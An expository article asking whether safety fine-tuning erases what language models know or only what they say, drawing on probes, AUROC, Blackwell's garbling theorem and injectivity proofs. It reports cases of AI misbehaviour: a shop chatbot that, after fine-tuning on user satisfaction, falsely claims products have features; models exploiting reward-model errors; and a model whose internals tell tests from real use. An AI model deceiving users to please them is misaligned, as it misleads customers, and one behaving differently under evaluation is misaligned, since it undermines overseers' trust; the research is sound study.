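# Does safety fine-tuning garble what a language model knows, or only what it says?

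## What safety fine-tuning is and where knowledge could be lost

Safety fine-tuning is the further training that developers give a large language model, after it has learned to predict text, to make its answers harmless, honest or otherwise acceptable. The model may then decline questions it used to answer, or answer them differently. Researchers disagree about how much this training changes the information inside the model. The information may still be there for someone with the right tools to read, or the training may have damaged it beyond recovery.

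*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama-3-8b, an open model from Meta, acts as a shop's chatbot. The model was given a listing of three microwave ovens, which the customer could not see. The listing said that ovens A and C had a quick-start button, but for oven B the feature was "not specified". The customer wanted the cheapest oven with the button. The model correctly answered that A and C had it and that B's listing was unclear, but it recommended C at $566 even though A was cheaper at $471. After a round of fine-tuning on user satisfaction, the model answered that all three ovens had the button and recommended B at $377.

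Across the whole test, when the listing did not specify whether the requested feature was present, the model claimed it was 20.9% of the time before the fine-tuning and 84.5% afterwards. When the listing ruled the feature out, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

The fact about oven B was in the prompt both times. To measure the model's belief, Liang and colleagues also asked it directly whether a product had the feature and used the probability of a "yes". They concluded that the training had mostly left the belief alone but weakened the link between it and what the model claimed. That is plausible, but the measurement is weak. The question allowed only yes or no, so it had no right answer when the feature was unspecified, and a reply to a question is still something the model says.

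Facts that a model has memorised are harder to trace because they don't appear in the prompt. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 often gives false answers about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but occasionally gives true ones. A true answer is good evidence that the model still holds that particular fact, but it doesn't show whether the model still holds the facts it never states.

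### How developers train a model

A language model is a formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pre-training sets the weights by repeating a simple step. A program feeds the model text, the model assigns probabilities to the next word, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The model predicts the word after "The capital of France is" better if its weights somehow encode the answer, so it learns many facts in pre-training. The resulting base model continues text, errors included, and has no particular tendency to be helpful.

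Supervised fine-tuning continues the same procedure on examples of good answers, which people usually write or select. Preference fine-tuning uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such marks to score answers. A wider gap between two scores means that people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

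Without a constraint, this last step would push the model towards any answer that scores well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those it started with. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the model's answers lose their variety. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how repeated rounds of RLHF can still end in poor answers with high scores despite the penalty. This can happen when each new reward model is trained on the output of a model that already exploits the previous reward model's errors.

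Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which serves the same goal without a separate reward model. DPO uses the marked pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, making the largest corrections on the pairs that the model ranks most wrongly. It also discourages the model from moving far from the starting model. Human comparisons are still used. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) lists preference selection among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers.

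All these methods score what the model writes, and none has a term for what goes on inside it. Any internal change is therefore a by-product, and researchers have to examine the model's internals to find out what changed.

### Text, hidden states and weights

A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. The model passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word position. In Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion weights, each hidden state has 4,096 entries. The model computes the probabilities for the next word from the hidden state at the top of the stack. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), the weights store facts, and when the model judges a sentence such as "The city of New York is in the United States", it retrieves the relevant fact into the hidden states at certain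 layers and positions, which then guide its verdict.

A language model's written text, hidden states and weights can all carry information, and a fact can be lost from one of them but remain in the others.

A model's output can lose information that its hidden states retain. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and includes models that ended up giving the same verdict in every case. Yet a small classifier, fitted to the hidden states before that training and reused unchanged, could still pick out the truth.

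Because a model's text is computed from its hidden states, a loss in the hidden states alone can happen only at a particular layer and position, or for a particular method of reading them. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied DPO to a three-billion-weight Llama model. Afterwards a simple classifier was worse at telling preferred from rejected answers by their hidden states, while the model's average score on a test of conversational answers rose from 6.33 to 6.45. This shows only that the combination can occur, because the classifier looked for human preference rather than a fact, and the model had already been fine-tuned before the experiment.

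A model that has lost a fact from its weights can still state it when the prompt supplies it. The microwave listing is the extreme case, because its details were never in the weights, yet the model repeated them correctly before the extra training. A test of whether a memorised fact has survived must therefore keep that fact out of the prompt.

### Probes and AUROC

The small classifier in these experiments is a probe. To build one, a researcher collects hidden states for, say, a few hundred true and false statements, labels them, and fits a formula that turns a hidden state into a score. A linear probe uses a weighted sum,

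score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where the h's are the entries of the hidden state and the w's are what the researcher fits. If the score separates true from false on statements that played no part in the fitting, the hidden states carry that distinction in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Whether the model itself makes any use of it is a separate matter.

A probe's accuracy is informative only when it is tested on statements that weren't used to fit it. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) fitted probes to 48 prompts, half of them politically sensitive in China, and got 100% accuracy on those prompts at every layer tested. Probes that separated food from technology did equally well. But probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels also reached 100% at nearly every layer, because a probe that weighs 4,096 numbers can fit almost any labelling of 48 prompts. On prompts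 left out of the fitting, accuracy fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, which is no better than guessing, and was between 73% and 100% with the real ones.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if fine-tuning cut every score in half, although a fixed cut-off at 0.5 would then misjudge all three true statements.

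### Who needs to know

People who check a model without trusting its answers would like its hidden states to hold more information than its text does. Developers already examine these states. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish safety tests from real use, which affects how much good behaviour in a test can reassure anyone. In the Qwen3 study, probes fitted to unrelated material helped to flag false answers. If fine-tuning garbled the hidden states as well as the text, such checks would fail when the text was unreliable.

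With dangerous knowledge, by contrast, the hope is that safety fine-tuning removes it. A refusal to discuss virology is weak protection if the model still knows the virology, especially if anyone can download and retrain the model's weights. Anthropic does not treat a refusal as evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. It ran its automated biology tests for Claude Opus 5 on several versions of the model, including a "helpful-only" one without the harmlessness safeguards, and reported the highest score. On one virology test that score was 0.59, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

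Someone who asks a model about the 1989 Tiananmen protests sees only its text, and cannot learn facts that survive only in its hidden states. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere, and found that the Chinese models refused more often, wrote shorter answers and made more factual errors. Their study is observational, so it cannot show the cause, but other work points towards fine-tuning. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), an attempt to match the hidden states of a Qwen2.5 base model to those of its fine-tuned version worked on harmless prompts but failed on China-sensitive ones. A pair of Llama-2 models showed no such gap. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on alignment methods as tools of censorship, China's internet regulator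 also reportedly requires developers to keep 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline, about half of them political.

### The competing hypotheses

On one view, safety fine-tuning changes only what a model says. Frank writes, "Models do not lack the knowledge that alignment constrains." In Frank's account, a model detects a topic, and a learned routing step then determines whether it answers, refuses or recites an approved line. The training procedure gives this view some support, since the penalty discourages large departures from the starting model. Evidence that training can make facts easier to state also supports it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning got models to produce facts they had previously failed to give, most readily those that had already appeared in some of 128 sampled answers. If training can get a model to state a fact it already knew,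 other training could plausibly stop it from stating a fact without deleting that fact.

The opposing view is that fine-tuning garbles the knowledge itself. (In the theory David Blackwell founded, garbling means processing a signal without observing the world again, which can lose information but never add any.) Fine-tuning changes the same weights that store the facts, and little prevents it from damaging facts that no training prompt covers. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the false answers that follow supervised training on new facts as forgetting of old ones, and measures this forgetting on well-known facts kept out of the training. Older studies also report an "alignment tax", a fall in factual test scores as RLHF optimizes harder for reward. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reviews these reports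 but adds a contrary finding, that models trained to reason recalled structured knowledge better than their base models did.

The same observation can often support either answer. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes five recognisably political patterns in a base model's hidden states. All five were inactive in the fine-tuned version on all 84 test prompts, which looks as if fine-tuning erased the political content. But the paper's subtitle calls the partisan structure "intact", and the same prompts activated a substantially different set of patterns in the fine-tuned model, so the content may have moved to those patterns.

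A third view, between these two, is that the outcome depends on both the fact and the training. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested this in small networks trained on artificial sequences, where they could calculate exactly what a perfect predictor would know. They then fine-tuned the networks on a task that needed only part of that knowledge and tracked what happened to the rest. After supervised fine-tuning, the part that helps predict the next word was 98% as readable from the hidden states as before, but its influence on the network's decisions had dropped to 15% of the original. When training included a penalty of ordinary strength for moving away from the network's starting point, its decisions continued to use that knowledge. Erasure took 50,000 training steps instead of 5,000, along with strong weight decay, which steadily shrinks any weight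 that training does not maintain. It affected only information that neither the reward nor next-word prediction required.

In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Llama-3.1-8B on medical questions. This is not safety training, but it uses the same technique. The model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65% to 44%, while its multiple-choice results on other subjects held steady. They then examined 300 trivia questions that had gone from right to wrong. In 77.3% of them the fault was in the answer's length or format, and others were plain errors. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model again answered 90% of the 300 correctly. The knowledge needed for the other 10% may be gone from the weights, or the model may need a better prompt.

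## Blackwell's theorem and what counts as garbling

Testing whether fine-tuning garbles a model's knowledge requires an exact definition of garbling. Statistical decision theory supplies one in a theorem that grew out of two papers by the statistician David Blackwell, from 1951 and 1953. The theorem connects the idea that one source of information is a degraded copy of another with the idea that nobody making a decision would have reason to prefer the copy.

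### States, signals and decisions

In this theory, a state is a fact that someone cares about but cannot observe directly, such as whether a claim is true. A signal is anything observable whose probabilities depend on the state. Blackwell called a signal an "experiment", and information theorists call it a "channel". A model's hidden state, despite its name in machine learning, is a signal here, as is the text the model writes.

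A model normally computes the same hidden state for the same prompt, so the probabilities have to come from the choice of prompt. If someone draws claims at random from a large collection, the hidden state will indicate the right verdict for some fraction of the true claims and some fraction of the false ones. A different collection could give different fractions.

A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a utility u(a, s) for each action a in each state s. The decision maker starts with prior probabilities π(s), observes the signal, and takes the action with the highest expected utility given that observation. Write κ(x | s) for the probability of observing x when the state is s. The value of the signal to this decision maker is then

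V(κ) = Σₓ maxₐ Σₛ π(s) κ(x | s) u(a, s).

The maximum stands inside the first sum because the decision maker can choose a different action for each observation.

A garbling is a second signal that someone could make from a first without another look at the state, for example by rounding a thermometer reading to the nearest ten degrees or passing it on over a crackling phone line. To put this in symbols, write the first signal as a table κ₁ with one column per state and one row per observation, so that each column adds up to 1. Let λ be a table of the same kind, with the probability of each new observation given each old one. The second signal is a garbling of the first if

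λκ₁ = κ₂

for some λ with no negative entries and columns that add up to 1. The same λ has to work in every state. If the processing could vary with the state, it could smuggle in fresh information.

Notation varies between sources. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) also puts λ on the left but numbers the signals the other way round, so κ₁ is the garbled one. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) and QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* give each state a row instead of a column, which moves the garbling matrix to the right. The conventions are equivalent, but anyone who mixes them may garble a signal's input when they meant to garble its output, which can have very different effects.

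### A flattering report

Suppose that a model's hidden state matches the truth of a yes/no claim 90% of the time, for true and false claims alike. Fine-tuning has taught the model to please its users. It answers "yes" whenever its hidden state points to "yes", and also half the time when its hidden state points to "no". With columns for true and false claims and rows for "yes" and "no", the calculation is

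```
      λ               κ₁                κ₂
| 1    0.5 |     | 0.9  0.1 |     | 0.95  0.55 |
| 0    0.5 |  ×  | 0.1  0.9 |  =  | 0.05  0.45 |
```

For a true claim, the hidden state indicates "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. The model keeps every "yes" and changes half of the "no" cases to "yes", so it answers "yes" with probability 0.95.

If a claim is equally likely to be true or false, someone who could read the hidden state would guess right 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the answers does best by believing them, and is right about 95% of the true claims and 45% of the false ones, or 70% overall. Only the "yes" answers have become less reliable. A "no" is still right 90% of the time, as in the hidden state, but the model now answers "yes" to three quarters of all claims, and only 63% of those are true.

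Guessing accuracy can understate such a loss. Someone who gains 1 by acting on a true claim, loses 3 by acting on a false one, and gets nothing by not acting should act only if the claim is at least 75% likely to be true. The hidden state is worth 0.3 per claim to them, but the flattering answers are worth nothing because a "yes" never makes them confident enough to act.

| Signal | "Yes" if true | "Yes" if false | Guessing accuracy |
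|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Flattering report | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Labels swapped | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Always "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Swapping the labels loses no information in this sense, because a reader who knows about the swap can undo it. A model that always asserted the opposite of what its hidden state indicated would be thoroughly dishonest and badly calibrated, but such a reader could still recover what the hidden state indicated. If a model always answers "yes", its answers carry no information, and readers can do no better than chance.

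The flattering λ also has an ordinary matrix inverse, but its entries include −1 and 2, which aren't probabilities, so nobody can apply it to a single answer. It does work on averages. Someone who knows λ and counts the answers to thousands of claims can infer that the hidden state pointed to "no" twice as often as the model said "no", but can't tell for which claims.

### The theorem and its proof

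By Blackwell's theorem, the following two conditions are equivalent for any two signals about the same states:

1. κ₂ is a garbling of κ₁, so that λκ₁ = κ₂ for some λ.
2. Every decision maker does at least as well with κ₁ as with κ₂, whatever their prior probabilities and utilities.

When they hold, κ₁ is above κ₂ in the Blackwell order. If each signal is a garbling of the other, as with swapped labels, the two count as equal.

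The first condition implies the second. Someone with a rule for acting on κ₂ can still use it if they are given κ₁ instead. They observe x, use λ to draw a simulated observation y, and apply their rule to y. In every state, y has the same probabilities as it would under κ₂, so their expected utility is the same. In symbols, if d is a table with the probability of each action given each observation, then dκ₂ = d(λκ₁) = (dλ)κ₁, so dλ is a rule for κ₁ that gives each action the same probability in every state as d does for κ₂. The best rule for κ₁ does at least as well.

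The converse is harder to prove because it starts from a much weaker assumption. If nobody is ever better off with κ₂, then for each decision problem, some way λ of processing κ₁ does as well as κ₂. But λ could differ between problems, and matching κ₂'s expected utility doesn't guarantee matching all its probabilities. The theorem requires a single λ that reproduces κ₂ exactly.

Börgers, drawing on a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and M. A. Girshick, obtains this λ from a game between two players. The first player assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to every combination of observation and state, and the second player chooses λ. The first player's score is the total expected loss when the observations come from λκ₁, minus the total when they come from κ₂. By assumption, the second player can answer any set of losses with a λ that keeps the score at zero or below. The game has an equilibrium, in which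 the second player has one λ that does this against all possible losses. If λκ₁ gave some observation a higher probability than κ₂ does in some state, the first player could make the score positive by assigning a loss of 1 to that combination and 0 to everything else. So no entry of λκ₁ is larger than the matching entry of κ₂, and since the columns of both tables add up to 1, the tables are identical.

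Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved the easy direction of the theorem in general but the converse only for two states, and described the general case as unsolved. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for signals with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed that restriction. Some authors therefore call the result the Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem.

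QuantEcon, drawing on later work by the economist Richard Kihlstrom, also describes the order in terms of beliefs. A signal moves the decision maker's belief away from the prior, and garbling the signal can only average the resulting beliefs together. In the flattering example, the hidden state moves the probability that a claim is true from 50% to either 90% or 10%. The "yes" answers combine two 90% cases with every 10% case, which gives 63%. A signal that can move someone's belief further than κ₁ ever does is therefore not a garbling of κ₁.

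### Signals that nobody can rank

The order is only partial because many pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Suppose signal A is right 80% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, while signal B gives "yes" for half of the true claims and none of the false ones, so its "yes" is never wrong. If true and false claims are equally likely, someone who only wants to guess right should choose A, which gives an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.75 for B.

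Now suppose that acting on a true claim gains 1, acting on a false one loses 9, and doing nothing gains nothing. Acting has a positive expected payoff only when the claim is more than 90% likely to be true. Signal A never raises that probability above 80%, so it is worthless here. Signal B shows that a quarter of all claims are certainly true, so it is worth 0.25. Blackwell's test for two states and two outcomes ranks one signal above another exactly when the first signal's range of possible beliefs covers the second's. A's beliefs run from 20% to 80% and B's from 33% to 100%, so neither range covers the other.

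A fine-tuned model can be related to its base model as B is to A. If the base model's answers behaved like A and fine-tuning made the model cautious enough to behave like B, its answers would become worse for guessers and better for people who must avoid a false "yes". The model's hidden states could shift in the same way. The theorem allows this because the fine-tuned model doesn't compute its hidden states from those of the base model. But a model's text comes from its own hidden states plus some randomness in the choice of words, so it is always a garbling of those hidden states taken together.

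Scores that reduce a signal to one number hide this kind of disagreement. If ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.80 for A and 0.75 for B, which suggests A is simply better. Mutual information, which measures how much a signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average, has the same problem. Garbling can never raise it, but a signal with more of it isn't always higher in the Blackwell order. QuantEcon compares B with its mirror image, a signal that gives "yes" for every true claim and for half of the false ones. (A flattering model with a perfect hidden state would produce this signal.) B and its mirror image both carry 0.31 bits of mutual information. Yet someone who changes their action when the probability of truth crosses 20% gets 0.05 from the mirror image and nothing from B. At a 60% threshold, they get 0.05 from the mirror image and 0.10 from B.

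### Testing for a garbling

When both tables are known, a computer can check whether a garbling exists by looking for a matrix λ that satisfies the linear equations λκ₁ = κ₂, has no negative entries, and has columns that each add up to 1. This is a linear programming problem, which Rauh and colleagues note is computationally easy. A and B can be checked by hand. The only matrix that turns A into B contains the entry −1/6, and the only one that turns B into A contains −0.4, so neither is a garbling of the other.

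However, the test requires exact equality, so small errors can produce a wrong result. In the flattering example, suppose a researcher estimates from a sample that the model answers "yes" to 95.5% of true claims, when the real figure is 95%. The equations then require a probability of about 1.006, so the program wrongly reports that the answers are not a garbling of the hidden state. Rounding errors can cause the same mistake.

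The garbling relation is more fragile when there are more states. Blackwell considered a signal that gives "yes" with probability 0, ½ and 1 in three states. Any two-outcome garbling of it must have a middle probability exactly halfway between the outer two. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 meet this condition, but 0.1, 0.51 and 0.9 don't. Blackwell pointed out that an arbitrarily small change can destroy the relation. So when researchers estimate tables from a finite number of prompts, a bare "no" from the test is very weak evidence against garbling.

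Comparing states two at a time isn't enough either. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, give an example with three kinds of request that look identical to the software choosing a model's response. Asking a question or assisting is acceptable for the first, asking or declining for the second, and declining or assisting for the third. Any two kinds share an acceptable response, so confusing them looks harmless when they are compared in pairs. But whichever response the software picks will be wrong for one of the three.

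### Deficiency

A better question than whether κ₂ is a garbling of κ₁ is how nearly it is one. The French-born statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure for this in 1964, called deficiency. van Rooyen and Williamson (2014), in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, define a version that weights the states by their prior probabilities:

δ(κ₁, κ₂) = min over λ of Σₛ π(s) Σᵧ |κ₂(y | s) − (λκ₁)(y | s)|.

This quantity is the total difference in probability that remains after κ₁ is processed to resemble κ₂ as closely as possible. If every state has a positive prior probability, it is zero exactly when κ₂ is a garbling of κ₁. It is also computed by solving a linear program, but a small error in the tables now causes only a small error in the answer.

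If someone's gains and losses all lie between −1 and 1, having κ₁ instead of κ₂ lowers their expected payoff by at most δ(κ₁, κ₂), and in some decision problem it lowers it by exactly that much. With even prior odds, A falls short of B by 0.125 and B falls short of A by 0.2. The flattering answers fall short of the hidden state by 0.42. Someone who gains 1 for each right guess and loses 1 for each wrong one does worse by 0.40 on average with the flattering answers than with the hidden state, which is close to the maximum loss of 0.42.

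van Rooyen and Williamson used deficiency to explain when a network can learn features that serve any later task. They proved that such features exist if and only if a decoder can rebuild the original data from them with a low probability of error. If losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, using the features instead of the data then costs no more than that probability on any task, and the errors of several stacked layers at most add up. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning. If a decoder could rebuild the base model's hidden states from those of the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning would have destroyed nothing in them. A failure to rebuild them would be harder to interpret, because the decoder has to recover everything, including details that nobody cares about.

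In *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, Banerjee and Montúfar (2018) trained networks to minimize a deficiency. On standard image sets, their networks learned more compressed representations than an established method based on mutual information, kept as much of the relevant information, and handled corrupted images better. But they defined deficiency by processing the input of a signal, whereas Blackwell's garbling processes its output. In one of their examples, a signal shows the result of a coin toss but comes out blank one time in six, and a second signal copies the first but blanks out a further fifth of the results. The second signal has lost information, but its deficiency in their sense is zero. So a low "deficiency" in a paper on representation learning doesn't guarantee that Blackwell's kind of information has been preserved.

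Li and Shen measured a loss close to Blackwell's kind on the features of real language models. They considered a controller, software that decides whether a model should assist, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller saw the text of the policy in force and two on/off features, which a second network had extracted from the hidden states of the small model SmolLM2. Human raters had scored all three responses to each request. Because there were finitely many cases, Li and Shen could calculate the lowest average loss that any controller could achieve with this input. On a scale from 0 to 1, it was between 0.035 and 0.117 higher than the lowest average loss achievable with full information about the request.

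In one pair of requests, which they picked out afterwards as an illustration, the first was harmless and the second asked for fabricated documents. Both had the same policy and the same two feature values, so the controller had to treat them alike. Its best option was to refuse both, which gave an average loss of 0.31, compared with the 0.05 possible with full information. More training for the controller could not have closed that gap. The result concerns only two chosen features, though, and the complete hidden states may well have differed between the two requests.

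### The Blackwell order as a measure of knowledge

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, has explored the Blackwell order as a formalization of knowledge. Flint wanted a way to establish what an agent knows when nobody trusts it to answer honestly. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner might want to switch it off if it turned out to have a sophisticated grasp of human psychology, but would have much less reason to worry if it had only stored recordings from which someone could work out human psychology.

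The Blackwell order suits the first part of this task because it needs only the probabilities that connect the agent's internal states to the world, not the agent's answers. It ranks those internal states by how useful they would be for any goal. A garbling never helps, but it does no harm to someone whose choice didn't depend on the lost detail. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that an AI whose picture of the world is a garbling of reality will decide badly whatever its objective.

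Flint concluded that the order helps only a little, and that we can't use it to determine whether the vacuum cleaner understands people or just records them. Computation never moves a signal up the order, so a raw recording ranks at least as high as any conclusion someone draws from it, even though only the conclusion looks like knowledge. Flint suggested that the difference has to do with limited storage, since an agent that can't keep everything must work out what is worth keeping.

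A commenter raised a more basic objection. Blackwell's theorem considers every possible utility function, including ones that make any given piece of information valuable. For example, someone could bet money on whether a prompt ended with a space. If fine-tuning made a model's hidden states forget trailing spaces, that person would be worse off, so the new hidden states would not rank above the old ones in Blackwell's order. The order therefore can't separate relevant information from trivia. The commenter thought one could restrict the utility functions or limit the reader's computation, but saw no reason why the same fixes wouldn't work equally well for mutual information.

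The objection is sound if the state includes everything about the prompt, but it is much weaker if the researcher picks a narrower state. If the only states are "the claim is true" and "the claim is false", utilities can't depend on any other feature of the prompt, and trailing spaces matter only if they are evidence about the truth. The Blackwell order then gives a useful comparison, but only for that choice of state.

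The example by Rauh and colleagues that prompted the exchange shows how much depends on this choice. It has three states and two signals, X₁ and X₂, each either 0 or 1.

| State | Probability of the state | Chance that X₁ = 1 | Chance that X₂ = 1 | Payoff of action 0 | Payoff of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

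X₁ is a blurred version of X₂. It has the same probability, 1/3, for states 0 and 1, which is the average of X₂'s probabilities for them. X₁ also carries less mutual information, 0.31 bits against 0.66, yet it is the better signal for this decision. The best plan with X₁ is to take action 0 after a 0 and action 1 after a 1, which earns 1/2 on average, compared with 3/8 for the best plan with X₂.

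X₂ does worse because most of its extra information concerns state 0, where no action yields any reward, and it makes state 1 look much like state 2, which the decision maker needs to tell apart. Rauh and colleagues call the blurring coarse-graining. Unusually, it merges states 0 and 1 before the signal measures them, which puts the extra matrix on the right of κ instead of the left. Blackwell's theorem does not guarantee that this kind of processing is harmful.

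Rauh and colleagues found one aspect of the example paradoxical. The two signals are exactly equivalent for learning whether the state is 2, and X₁ reveals nothing else about the state, yet X₁ is better for the decision in the table. The commenter answered that the equivalence covers only decisions whose payoffs depend solely on whether the state is 2. The decision in the table also pays differently in states 0 and 1, so the equivalence doesn't apply to it. This answer seems right, and it removes the paradox without changing the result.

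The example is a reason not to infer too much from merged cases in fine-tuning. When a model turns its hidden states into text, it processes a signal that already exists, so a reader can't make better decisions from the text than from the hidden states. But fine-tuning also changes how the model computes its hidden states from the prompt. If it makes the model treat two kinds of prompt alike, the new hidden states may carry fewer bits than the old ones and still be better for some decisions.

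Paxton lists a practical test of the Blackwell order for language models' internal representations as an open problem, and suggests that probes might provide one. Testing the order by linear programming requires the probability of every possible observation in every state of the world. No one can draw up that table for a hidden state with 4,096 entries, because two different prompts will hardly ever produce exactly the same hidden state. Researchers can instead measure how well a particular decoder of limited power, such as a linear probe, performs on the hidden states.

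## Why the answer depends on who reads the hidden states

If a reader (a person or program trying to work something out from the hidden states) has unlimited computing power, the hidden states of the base model and the fine-tuned model are equally informative about every property of the prompt. This follows from a general theorem about how language models process prompts, and it would be true even if fine-tuning had wrecked the model. So even a complete table of probabilities for the hidden states would not settle whether fine-tuning garbles them.

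### Different prompts give different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a language model of the standard design almost surely gives any two different prompts different hidden states at the last word position. Such a mapping is called injective, or one-to-one. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 when the developer draws the starting weights at random from a continuous distribution. The theorem also assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite prompt length, a finite number of gradient steps in training (the small weight adjustments described earlier), and a model built from analytic functions, which are very smooth.

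The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. It isn't zero everywhere, because for any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues can construct weights that give them different hidden states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving two prompts the same hidden state, and because the number of pairs is finite, this holds for all pairs at once. Training preserves this result because, except on another set with no volume, a gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights but can't flatten a region that has volume into one that has none.

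Fine-tuning consists of more gradient steps, so the argument applies to it too. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to every layer and to a broad class of smooth training methods, which should include DPO. The extended proof does not cover training that clips gradients or rounds weights to low precision, both of which are common.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts drawn from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and found no two with the same hidden state in any of six models. They then took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest together, added every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Their algorithm SIPIT recovers a prompt from its hidden states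 at one layer by trying tokens at each position in turn until the model reproduces the observed hidden state. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, averaging 28 seconds for a 20-token prompt.

Someone who has the fine-tuned model's hidden state could thus, in principle, work out the prompt, feed it to the base model and read off the base model's hidden state. The same procedure works in the other direction. Since each hidden state can be produced from the other, the two rank equally in the Blackwell order, like a signal and a copy with swapped labels, and by this standard fine-tuning has destroyed no information.

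But the argument works for any model. The theorem also covers an untrained network with random weights, so that network's hidden states contain as much information as those of the most knowledgeable model. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already found this problem with BERT, a language model from Google, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They showed that if no two of BERT's hidden states are identical, those states contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would teach researchers about language but nothing about BERT.

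When Pimentel and colleagues trained probes to label parts of speech in Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the label remained with BERT's hidden states, but only 0.23 bits with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's hidden states are at least as informative, because they determine the word, which in turn determines the fastText vector. The probes couldn't extract all of that information from a limited number of examples.

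### Rounding and the cost of recovery

The theorem is about exact real numbers, but computers round. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries. If each takes 16 bits, there are at most 2^65,536 possible hidden states at one position. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so prompts of 3,900 tokens outnumber the possible hidden states. Some of these prompts must therefore share a hidden state, though nearly all of them are gibberish.

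Ordinary text is much less prone to collisions. Using prompts cut from 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models when the hidden states had 16 bits per entry or were rounded to 8. Rounding them to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Rounding the weights seems to do less harm than rounding the hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, and SIPIT still recovered every test prompt from two of those models.

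Very repetitive prompts are an exception. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under an assumption about how the model encodes position, the hidden states of a sequence and a copy that repeats its last token once more get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. This is compatible with the theorem that guarantees a gap between hidden states, because the gap can be small. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states apart.

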